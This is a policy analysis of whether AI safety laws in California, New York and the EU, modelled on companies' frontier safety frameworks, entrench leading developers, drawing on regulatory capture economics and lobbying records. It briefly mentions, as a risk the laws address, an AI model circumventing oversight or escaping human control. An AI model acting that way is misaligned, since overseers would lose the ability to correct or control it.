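# Do laws modelled on leading AI developers' safety frameworks entrench those developers?

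## What did lawmakers take from the AI companies' own safety frameworks?

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. AI companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have codified the practice by making the documents the basis of legal duties.

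Critics argue that laws modelled on leading AI companies' safety frameworks entrench those companies by imposing costs on firms trying to enter the market or catch up, and by writing the leaders' idea of risk into statute. Defenders reply that size thresholds exempt small firms and that legislatures can revise the rules as evidence comes in. Both arguments depend on how much of the companies' practice the laws adopted, which differs considerably across the three texts.

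METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of a safety framework to a 2023 proposal by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2023), maker of the Claude models, was the first company to adopt it, under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts eleven others that have followed. METR's list includes Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also much smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic. In May 2024, 20 AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that included publishing a safety framework.

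### How a company framework works

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets out its own policy on severe risks in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies parts of that policy to the legal requirements of California and the EU. The older document remains the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026).

A framework starts from capability thresholds, which describe model abilities that would make severe harm more likely. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources, or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model makes small organisations substantially more capable, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them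 without human help. The framework has similar tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for loss of control over a model.

Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs a suite of tests and uses the scores as proxies for dangerous abilities. Because a score above the preset mark is not conclusive, the company also considers red-teaming (attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour), expert advice and more expensive third-party tests. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had.

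The result determines the safeguards, which feed into the decision to deploy. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further mitigations bring the risk down. The Decoder reported that an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards suffice and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision.

GPT-6 Astra went through this process in 2026 under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds. High covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that OpenAI thinks could open unprecedented new ones. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By September 1 it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold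 (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026), which meant stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later it released the model with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. OpenAI applied its own standard throughout, and crossing the highest threshold raised the safeguards it had to put in place but did not prevent the release.

### California's SB 53

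Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The legislature acknowledged its model in the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), where it credited the major developers with having established the "publication of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice". It added that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

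The main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train models above a set amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
2. defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (broadly, mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage from one incident), and assessing models against them;
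3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
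9. setting up internal governance to make sure the company carries out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

Topics 2 to 4 match the sequence in OpenAI's framework almost step for step. But the statute only requires a developer to describe how it handles them. It does not set a threshold, name a test or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* points out that neither state explicitly mandates specific tests, which leaves open how much testing compliance requires. In July 2025, California's legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator, but they later removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A developer now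 has to disclose how far it used third parties, but it may use none.

The law also requires a transparency report whenever a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report must include a website, a contact mechanism, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Here too the legislature used what companies already produced, by letting developers comply by putting the information in the system card or model card that companies customarily publish with a new model.

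Developers must also report to the state. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

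A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

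### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had acted, but the version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 is largely California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026. These dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

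The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding about industry best practice nearly word for word and lists the same ten topics. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law says "approaches". Gluck thinks the difference may have no practical effect, though it could signal a slightly greater expectation that companies put their processes into practice.

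New York goes further than California in administration. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having grounds for a reasonable belief, that one has occurred. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement covering ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Operating without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day. The office can issue rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. However, the New York law has no counterpart to California's whistleblower protections.

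### The EU Code's Safety and Security chapter

The EU arrived at company frameworks through a code of practice that supplements its AI Act. The Act imposes four extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. These do not include a written framework, and CSIS notes that the Act leaves the specific compliance measures open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills these gaps. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted its Safety and Security chapter over nine months, with comments from providers, civil society and other specialists. The Commission released the Code on July 10, 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

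The Code is a voluntary way to comply with duties that have been mandatory since August 2, 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those duties began on August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider that stays out of the Code can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate means.

A provider that signs the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* takes on ten commitments, which are much more specific than the American topic lists. The provider's framework must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The provider must explain why its criteria keep risk acceptable, apply a safety margin,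 and go ahead with development, release or use only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Under the Code, signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and a detailed report on each model by the time it reaches the market. They publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

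The table sets OpenAI's practice beside the three texts.

| Company practice (OpenAI) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code (signatories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tiers for each main risk | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds | Same topic, "in detail" | Define measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached |
| Tests before deployment, then expert review | No specific test; publish summaries of assessments and results | Same | Run evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing |
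| Safeguards in proportion to risk | Describe how mitigations follow from assessments | Same topic, "in detail" | Implement safeguards robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them |
| No deployment above acceptable risk | Describe how reviews enter the decision | Same topic, "in detail" | Proceed only if risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Some third-party evaluation | Describe the approach and disclose the extent of use | Same | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions for similarly safe models and where no qualified evaluator is available |
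| Public framework | Publish, with redactions; explain material changes within 30 days | Same | Unredacted copy to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Internal incident response plan | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The overlap extends beyond OpenAI. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched leading companies' public documents for passages matching each measure in the third draft of the chapter. CSIS summarises the result as a great deal of alignment, though it may not hold for every measure in the final text.

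CSIS describes a process of coevolution between 2023 and 2025, in which the same companies, academics and civil society groups contributed to the state bills and to the Code. A match between a law and a company's framework therefore doesn't prove that lawmakers simply copied the company. Still, what passed favours the companies' model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were the modest ones that "mirror industrial practice".

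### Three depths of codification

A law can require a company to have a safety framework, require it to follow the framework it wrote, or prescribe what the framework contains.

All three texts require a framework, although in Europe the requirement binds only signatories. This changed little for companies that already had one. Anthropic says much of its Californian compliance document evolved from practices it has followed for years. The requirement is a greater burden on large developers that had never written a framework or had kept theirs private.

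California and New York also require companies to follow their frameworks. This is the larger legal change, because a company can now be fined for breaking its own commitments. But each company still writes its own framework and can revise it at any time, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 by July. Some of those changes tightened the policy, such as one in April that gave the company's oversight trust the power to approve the choice of external reviewers.

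Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. On a plain reading, the penalty for breaking one's own framework applies to the compliance document, so it would not cover a more ambitious promise made only in the voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements about risk management might still apply to such a promise.

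Only the EU Code specifies in any depth what a safety framework must contain, and even it lets each signatory define its own risk tiers, as long as they are measurable and the company can justify them. California and New York list the topics a framework must cover but let the company decide where to set its thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. New York's office could add reporting requirements, but the statute gives it no express power to set risk thresholds.

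Influence also runs from lawmakers to companies, and the Code's effect is already visible in the risks OpenAI covers. In 2025 the company decided to handle persuasion risks outside its Preparedness Framework. Its 2026 compliance document lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with an approach it calls exploratory. CSIS finds that the EU's list of risks includes large-scale manipulation and that none of the American bills it examined do, so European rules are the likely reason OpenAI added it.

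The Code's quality standard may matter more to an entrant than its list of what a framework must contain. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best. A newcomer that signs therefore has to meet a standard that rises as the leading companies and outside researchers improve their methods. California's law lets a newcomer large enough to be covered write a modest framework and keep to it.

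## Why would such a law protect the largest companies?

The entrenchment argument starts from the point that these laws cost less for companies that already had a safety framework. Economists worked out most of the argument in the 1970s and 1980s by studying industries such as airlines, trucking and oil.

### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Companies can't compel people as governments can, so they have reason to put the government's power to their own use. They could ask for a subsidy, but that would attract newcomers who claim a share of it. Keeping newcomers out avoids this problem. Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulators will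 often slow the growth of new firms as well. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler thought that voters would reject most such schemes if they were informed and could vote on them directly. But they vote for representatives instead, and each vote covers thousands of issues. Someone who loses a few dollars to a rule has little reason to study it, while the industry has a lot at stake and pays attention.

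A rule with a public purpose can also serve private interests. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. There was a public reason for the limits, since heavy trucks damage roads, but railroads had another reason to favour them, because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroads. Concern for the roads can't explain that difference. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where trucks competed less with rail, and where the highways were better. A legislature that cared only about its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better highways, so his results fit a mixture of public and private motives.

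If California's and New York's laws protect the leading companies, they do so through the cost of compliance. Neither state decides who may develop a frontier model in the way the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly.

### How a cost to everyone can help one firm

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways of harming competitors. In predatory pricing, a large company sells at a loss to drive its rivals out and hopes to recover the money later. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, they produce less, so it can raise its price or take a larger share of the market at once, even if none of them closes. This strategy is profitable when it raises the price the company can charge for its current output by more than it raises the company's average cost. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing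 the dominant company almost nothing.

Much of the cost of a safety framework is fixed. A developer pays for drafting, testing and reporting however many customers it has, so the fixed cost is a smaller share of revenue for a larger company. A hypothetical fixed cost of $5 million a year would be 1 percent of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 0.01 percent for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

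An unequal burden does not by itself keep anyone out. An entrant stays out when F exceeds the profit it expects to make before paying F. A start-up with almost no revenue has a very high F/R, but investors may still fund it if they expect large profits later. A company with substantial revenue but thin margins might stay out because of even a modest F.

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, worked out when an incumbent benefits from such a rule. Let π(n) be the profit each firm makes, before fixed costs, when n firms compete. If the rule removes one competitor, the incumbent gains when

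π(n − 1) − π(n) > C

where C is what the rule costs the incumbent itself. The left side is the extra profit from weaker competition. C is smaller than F if the incumbent already does most of what the rule requires, but the incumbent can gain even when the two are equal.

Suppose that in a standard textbook market, a monopolist would earn $36 million, while two identical competitors would earn $16 million each. A rule that costs every firm $16 million leaves the second firm with no profit, so it leaves or never enters. The first firm then earns $20 million after paying the cost of the rule, $4 million more than it earned before. Hviid and Olczak show that a similar result holds in a wide range of models, and that a less efficient firm can sometimes exclude a more efficient one this way.

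The same arithmetic suggests that the argument may be weaker for AI. In this textbook market, five identical firms would earn $4 million each, and four would earn $5.76 million each. Each remaining firm would gain $1.76 million from the loss of the fifth, whereas a firm that lost its only competitor would gain $20 million. Several large companies compete at the frontier of AI, and they would still compete with each other if one more small developer were kept out. They would gain more from keeping out a developer that would have cut prices sharply.

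The compliance cost F also has to be large enough to change an entrant's decision. Anyone training a model above California's computing threshold is already paying for a very large training run, so a compliance cost that is small by comparison would deter only entrants who barely expected to break even.

Hviid and Olczak warn, based on their model, that incumbents have an incentive to "gold-plate" regulation, and that a company that seems to argue against its own interest may be hoping to drive out a competitor. The EU Code gives incumbents an unusually direct way to do this. It ties best practice to the methods that the most advanced providers accept, so those providers could raise every signatory's costs, including their own, by adopting more expensive methods. Those methods might also make models safer.

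### Alliances of moral and commercial interests

Companies seldom have to ask for protection in their own name. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) described how he reached this view while reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He found that many regulators understood economics well, although he had expected them to make expensive mistakes because they didn't. Some industry representatives were afraid that he would get rid of costly rules.

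Yandle's explanation is named after the bootleggers and Baptists who supported American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. The two groups did not need to share a motive. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the closures removed their legal competition. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

One of his older examples resembles writing company frameworks into law. In the thirteenth century, London's weavers obtained a provision in the Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in the realm to match the dimensions of London cloth, so they did not have to change anything they made.

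Yandle also argued that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. Codifying documents that companies already publish appeals to legislators for similar reasons, since they don't have to invent tests for a technology they may not understand. Legislators therefore have a reason to copy industry practice even if no company asks them to.

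The R Street Institute, a think tank, applies the theory to AI by casting safety advocates as the Baptists. It accepts that such alliances need not be cynical, but argues that the resulting costs fall more heavily on smaller firms and entrants. The theory can explain how a law gathers enough support to pass, but it doesn't establish whether the safety advocates are right about the danger. A company that profits from a safety rule may also believe in it.

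### Seeing the problem as the industry sees it

Large companies can also become entrenched by shaping what regulators believe. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) tried to explain why American financial regulators so often sided with banks before 2008. He thought bribes and the hope of a lucrative job were an incomplete explanation, since many regulators sincerely believed that deregulation served the public. He proposed that an industry can also gain influence because regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, look up to, or have in their social networks.

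Kwak supports these mechanisms with laboratory evidence. In one experiment, researchers labelled some people "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random. Participants in a bargaining game then offered the stars more money. If an arbitrary label can affect how people are treated, wealth and technical brilliance might well affect how a regulator hears an argument. However, Kwak is inferring how officials write rules from how students play games, and he acknowledges that experiments of this kind are unlikely to be practical in real regulation.

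His history of the crisis includes a decision that resembles the American AI laws. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed major investment banks to calculate their required capital with their own internal models. The commission received new oversight powers in exchange but hardly used them. California and New York similarly let each developer write the framework it must follow. The outcome in finance shows how much depends on whether the regulator has the skill and will to question a company's own account of its risks, though it doesn't show that the arrangement will fail in AI.

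Regulatory capture is hard to avoid in AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites work by Thomas Metcalf on three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and companies that know much more than their regulators. Dickinson then identifies two gaps in what regulators know. First, agencies struggle to recruit people who understand current AI systems. Second, even an agency with such people would not know how users behave, how engineers adjust a model after release, or how a company weighs safety against other aims. Much of this is practical knowledge that people inside the companies never write down. Regulators therefore have to ask the companies, which can then frame the problem as well as answer questions about it.

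### The critique in recent scholarship on AI

Dickinson argues that dominant technology companies promote standards that mirror their internal practices and present them as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different system designs will struggle to comply. SB 53 nearly fits this description, since its findings credit the large developers with establishing an industry best practice. However, his evidence comes from research on technology standards in general and from a letter in which OpenAI recommended that the US government ban models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI was asking the government to exclude a competitor, but not through a safety standard. Dickinson proposes relying on courts and general law, such as liability for harm, instead of writing statutes for each technology.

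Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is less hostile to special rules for the most advanced developers. He worries that because the frontier moves quickly, thresholds tied to a model's characteristics that cover only the leaders today will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He recommends regulating companies instead of models, which California's $500 million revenue test partly does for its main duties. Ball also expects other developers to follow the leading firms' practices. He counts this in favour of regulating the frontier, whereas Dickinson sees it as a danger.

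Other researchers use "capture" for almost the opposite complaint. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, who mainly feared that industry influence would leave AI unregulated, weaken the rules, or tilt them towards some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen interviewees described companies influencing what reaches the policy agenda, nine described companies managing the information policymakers receive, and seven described cultural capture through status. These figures are counts of the experts who mentioned each channel, not of how often companies succeeded in using it.

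The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* looks for evidence of the same kind of influence in press coverage. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and finds 249 cases that fit them in 100 articles from around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The count is therefore little evidence about California or New York. A newspaper can also report an attempt at influence that does not change the final text.

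These researchers worry about companies capturing a law by weakening it. But a weaker law costs entrants less to obey, so this kind of capture can reduce entrenchment.

### Costs, concepts and motive

The entrenchment argument combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that these laws burden entrants more than incumbents, that they write the incumbents' ideas of risk into statute, and that the incumbents intended this.

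Testing the claim about costs requires figures on what compliance costs firms of different sizes, and on how many firms enter or leave after a law takes effect. Only the cost added by the law counts, and that is small if customers, investors or another government would have demanded a safety framework anyway. Entry figures will be hard to interpret because so few companies train frontier models, and one more or one fewer could have many causes. Motive is irrelevant to this claim because F/R is the same whoever lobbied for the bill.

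A match between the statutes and the companies' own documents would be some evidence for the claim about concepts, but it could also mean that the companies had found a sensible method. The evidence would be stronger if a developer with a different but sound approach to safety could not comply, or if records showed that lawmakers had rejected another definition of risk because the leading companies disliked it. Even if a law exempted all small firms and cost them nothing, regulators might still learn to look only for the dangers that the largest companies look for.

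Motive is the hardest of the three to establish. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of having such a motive. Stigler proposed inferring a policy's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this reasoning because any regulation leaves some people better off and others worse off, so a search for winners will always find some. They write that a rule serving an industry well is "deeply insufficient" as proof of capture.

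The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust in factories once they had complied, and presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American law could also explain why the firms stopped asking. Similarly, an AI company's acceptance of a law after it passes does not by itself show that the company values the law as a barrier to competitors.

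What companies and their advisers say about a regulator can also be misleading evidence of capture. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

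They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges it should do three things:

1. give an account of the public interest that others could test and prove wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

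Capture would be hard to prove in the case of SB 53, from which California's legislators dropped a duty to retain an outside evaluator. To call the removal capture, a critic would have to argue that outside evaluation was worth its cost to the public, and then show that companies worked to remove the duty and that their efforts made a difference. Even then, the critic would not have proved that the companies wanted to exclude entrants. The duty would have raised F, so an incumbent that wished to burden its rivals had a reason to keep it.

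Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss some real capture. It is especially likely to miss cultural capture, because a regulator's beliefs always have more than one possible explanation. Kwak "completely" conceded this problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). His idea is most useful as a reason to give regulators independent expertise and let outsiders challenge the industry's advice, and is much weaker as an accusation against a particular law.

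The same caution should apply to companies that oppose regulation. ProMarket (2021) observes that industries have often fought new rules, so we can't assume that regulation always begins with their wishes. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that companies can use the accusation of capture to defeat rules they dislike. An incumbent may want a law because it will burden entrants, while another company may denounce the same law as capture to avoid paying for safety.

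### When a law that helps incumbents is still worth having

Stigler wrote that small firms have more influence in a legislature than in the market, so large firms don't get everything they want from politics. Regulators usually give small firms better terms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4 percent of their daily consumption, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Regulation also gives outsiders a say, and its procedures take time and money. Exemptions for small AI developers are therefore consistent with Stigler's theory and don't show that the large companies had no influence.

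Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong from weak capture by the effect on the public. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, special interests have reduced a rule's benefits, but the rule is still better than nothing. Even a rule that regulators wrote entirely to please an industry could be a case of weak capture. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) likewise warns against concluding from Stigler's work that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

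The benefit of a frontier AI law is the harm it prevents, and the costs are what companies spend on compliance and what customers lose if fewer companies compete. If a law lowered the yearly chance of an incident above California's $1 billion damage threshold by one percentage point, it would prevent at least $10 million in expected damage each year, not counting lives saved. That could justify a fair amount of compliance spending and some lost competition.

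Such a law may not lower the chance of harm at all. Neither American law forbids releasing a dangerous model, so any reduction has to come from companies taking more care because of public scrutiny and the threat of a fine. If those pressures change little, even a small barrier to entry outweighs the benefit.

The effect of such a law also depends on which entrants it keeps out. If a developer could make a profit only by skipping tests for catastrophic misuse, it would be leaving other people to bear the risk, and the public might be safer without it. Competition suffers, however, when the law excludes a developer whose model is as safe as the incumbents' but who cannot afford to document its safety. A size threshold keeps that developer in the market by sparing it the cost of compliance, but it also exempts small developers that would skip the tests.

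## Which companies asked for these laws, and which fought them?

Companies that wanted a safety law to keep out new competitors would lobby for expensive duties and try to extend them to small developers, while those that wanted to avoid regulation would lobby to weaken or stop the law. The fight over California's SB 53 is documented well enough to compare both predictions with what companies did.

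Ball observes that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for new regulatory barriers in recent decades, although large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. This is a reason to doubt that AI companies would seek new barriers.

### Who took sides on SB 53

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to register support for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists the company among dozens of supporters, including labour unions, the University of California and many AI safety groups. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill.

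Five business groups opposed the bill outright, among them the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the technology association TechNet registered as "oppose unless amended", meaning they wanted specific changes before they would drop their opposition. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September 5 amendments. But CCIA and the Chamber of Progress still urged Governor Newsom to veto the final bill, according to Tech Policy Press, which notes that such groups have leading AI companies among their members.

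OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz appear on neither list. Google's silence is weak evidence of its position, but the other three stated their views elsewhere.

OpenAI had fought SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In August 2025 Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have saved OpenAI money, because it had just announced that it would sign the Code, but it couldn't have kept anyone out of the market, because it would not have raised any entrant's costs.

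OpenAI also used the entrenchment argument against state regulation. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it told Newsom. After he signed SB 53, the company said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In another article, The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure the law's supporters.

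Meta did not publicly oppose the revised bill and later called it "a positive step", according to *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it partly shares the interests of new entrants. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the biggest danger of SB 53 was the precedent it set for states to regulate AI. He warned that start-ups could not navigate "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes", according to Industry Insider. The firm has also argued that state AI laws may violate the Constitution by burdening commerce between states, the United States Studies Centre reports. These objections would apply to almost any state AI law, whether or not it drew on the leading companies' frameworks.

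### What changed in the bills

SB 53 became stricter in July 2025 and then much weaker by early September. In July its author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add outside audits, a scale of penalties and a revenue threshold of $100 million. According to the committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), Anthropic had recently mentioned that threshold in its own proposal for a transparency law. The bill had previously covered any developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, so Anthropic's clearest contribution to the text exempted smaller developers.

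The table compares the July amendments with the September text.

| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Frontier developers below that line | No duties | Basic transparency report and incident reporting |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on knowledge, danger and repetition | $1 million per violation |
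| Assessments of risk from internal use | Publish | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Loss of control over a model | Report if it causes death, injury or loss of property | Report if it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. According to the September analysis, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This is unusually direct evidence that opponents' influence weakened the bill.

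The September text lowered the maximum penalty for the most serious violations but raised it for minor ones. In July the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that had knowingly broken the law more than once and created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A company that unknowingly published a harmless report late faced a fine of at most $10,000, and it had 30 days to fix a first offence before it could be fined. The September text dropped this grace period and set a single cap of $1 million. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that a company could now be fined $1 million for a paperwork error.

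The later changes helped developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million most, by exempting them from the safety framework requirement as well as the audits. A developer of that size is a more plausible challenger to OpenAI or Anthropic than a start-up with no revenue, so an incumbent that wanted to keep out competitors would have wanted the law to cover developers of that size. Developers with revenue under $100 million ended up slightly worse off, because the changes gave them a few light duties.

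CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet objected to any threshold based on a developer's size, rather than asking for a higher revenue threshold. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The expert working group that Newsom convened after his 2024 veto had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics.

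This argument looks like a request for a barrier to entry, because without a revenue threshold the full duties would also have applied to small developers. But in the same letter, the groups asked for less reporting, lighter enforcement and at least 60 days to correct a violation. They may have wanted a law that covered more companies and required less of each. They may also have used the argument simply because it was a good one against the bill.

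Anthropic later recruited one of the working group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as its chief global affairs officer, which critics might see as a sign that the company influenced the group. But the group's advice against thresholds based on the developer contradicted Anthropic's own proposal, and legislators dropped the audits that the committee had based on the group's report.

New York's RAISE Act also became weaker after the legislature passed it. According to Morrison Foerster, an amendment defined large developers by California's $500 million revenue threshold instead of by their use of computing power. The original act had set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat, and the amendment cut both by 90 percent. OpenAI backed the New York law and a similar one in Illinois, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen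 the AI law it once fought*. Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional objection to state AI laws would also apply to New York's.

### Political spending

In September 2025, Transformer reported in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* that companies were mostly making their complaints about SB 53 privately, in Wiener's office, after a much more public campaign against SB 1047. They objected to needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and conflicting state laws. Over the previous year, OpenAI had also hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party.

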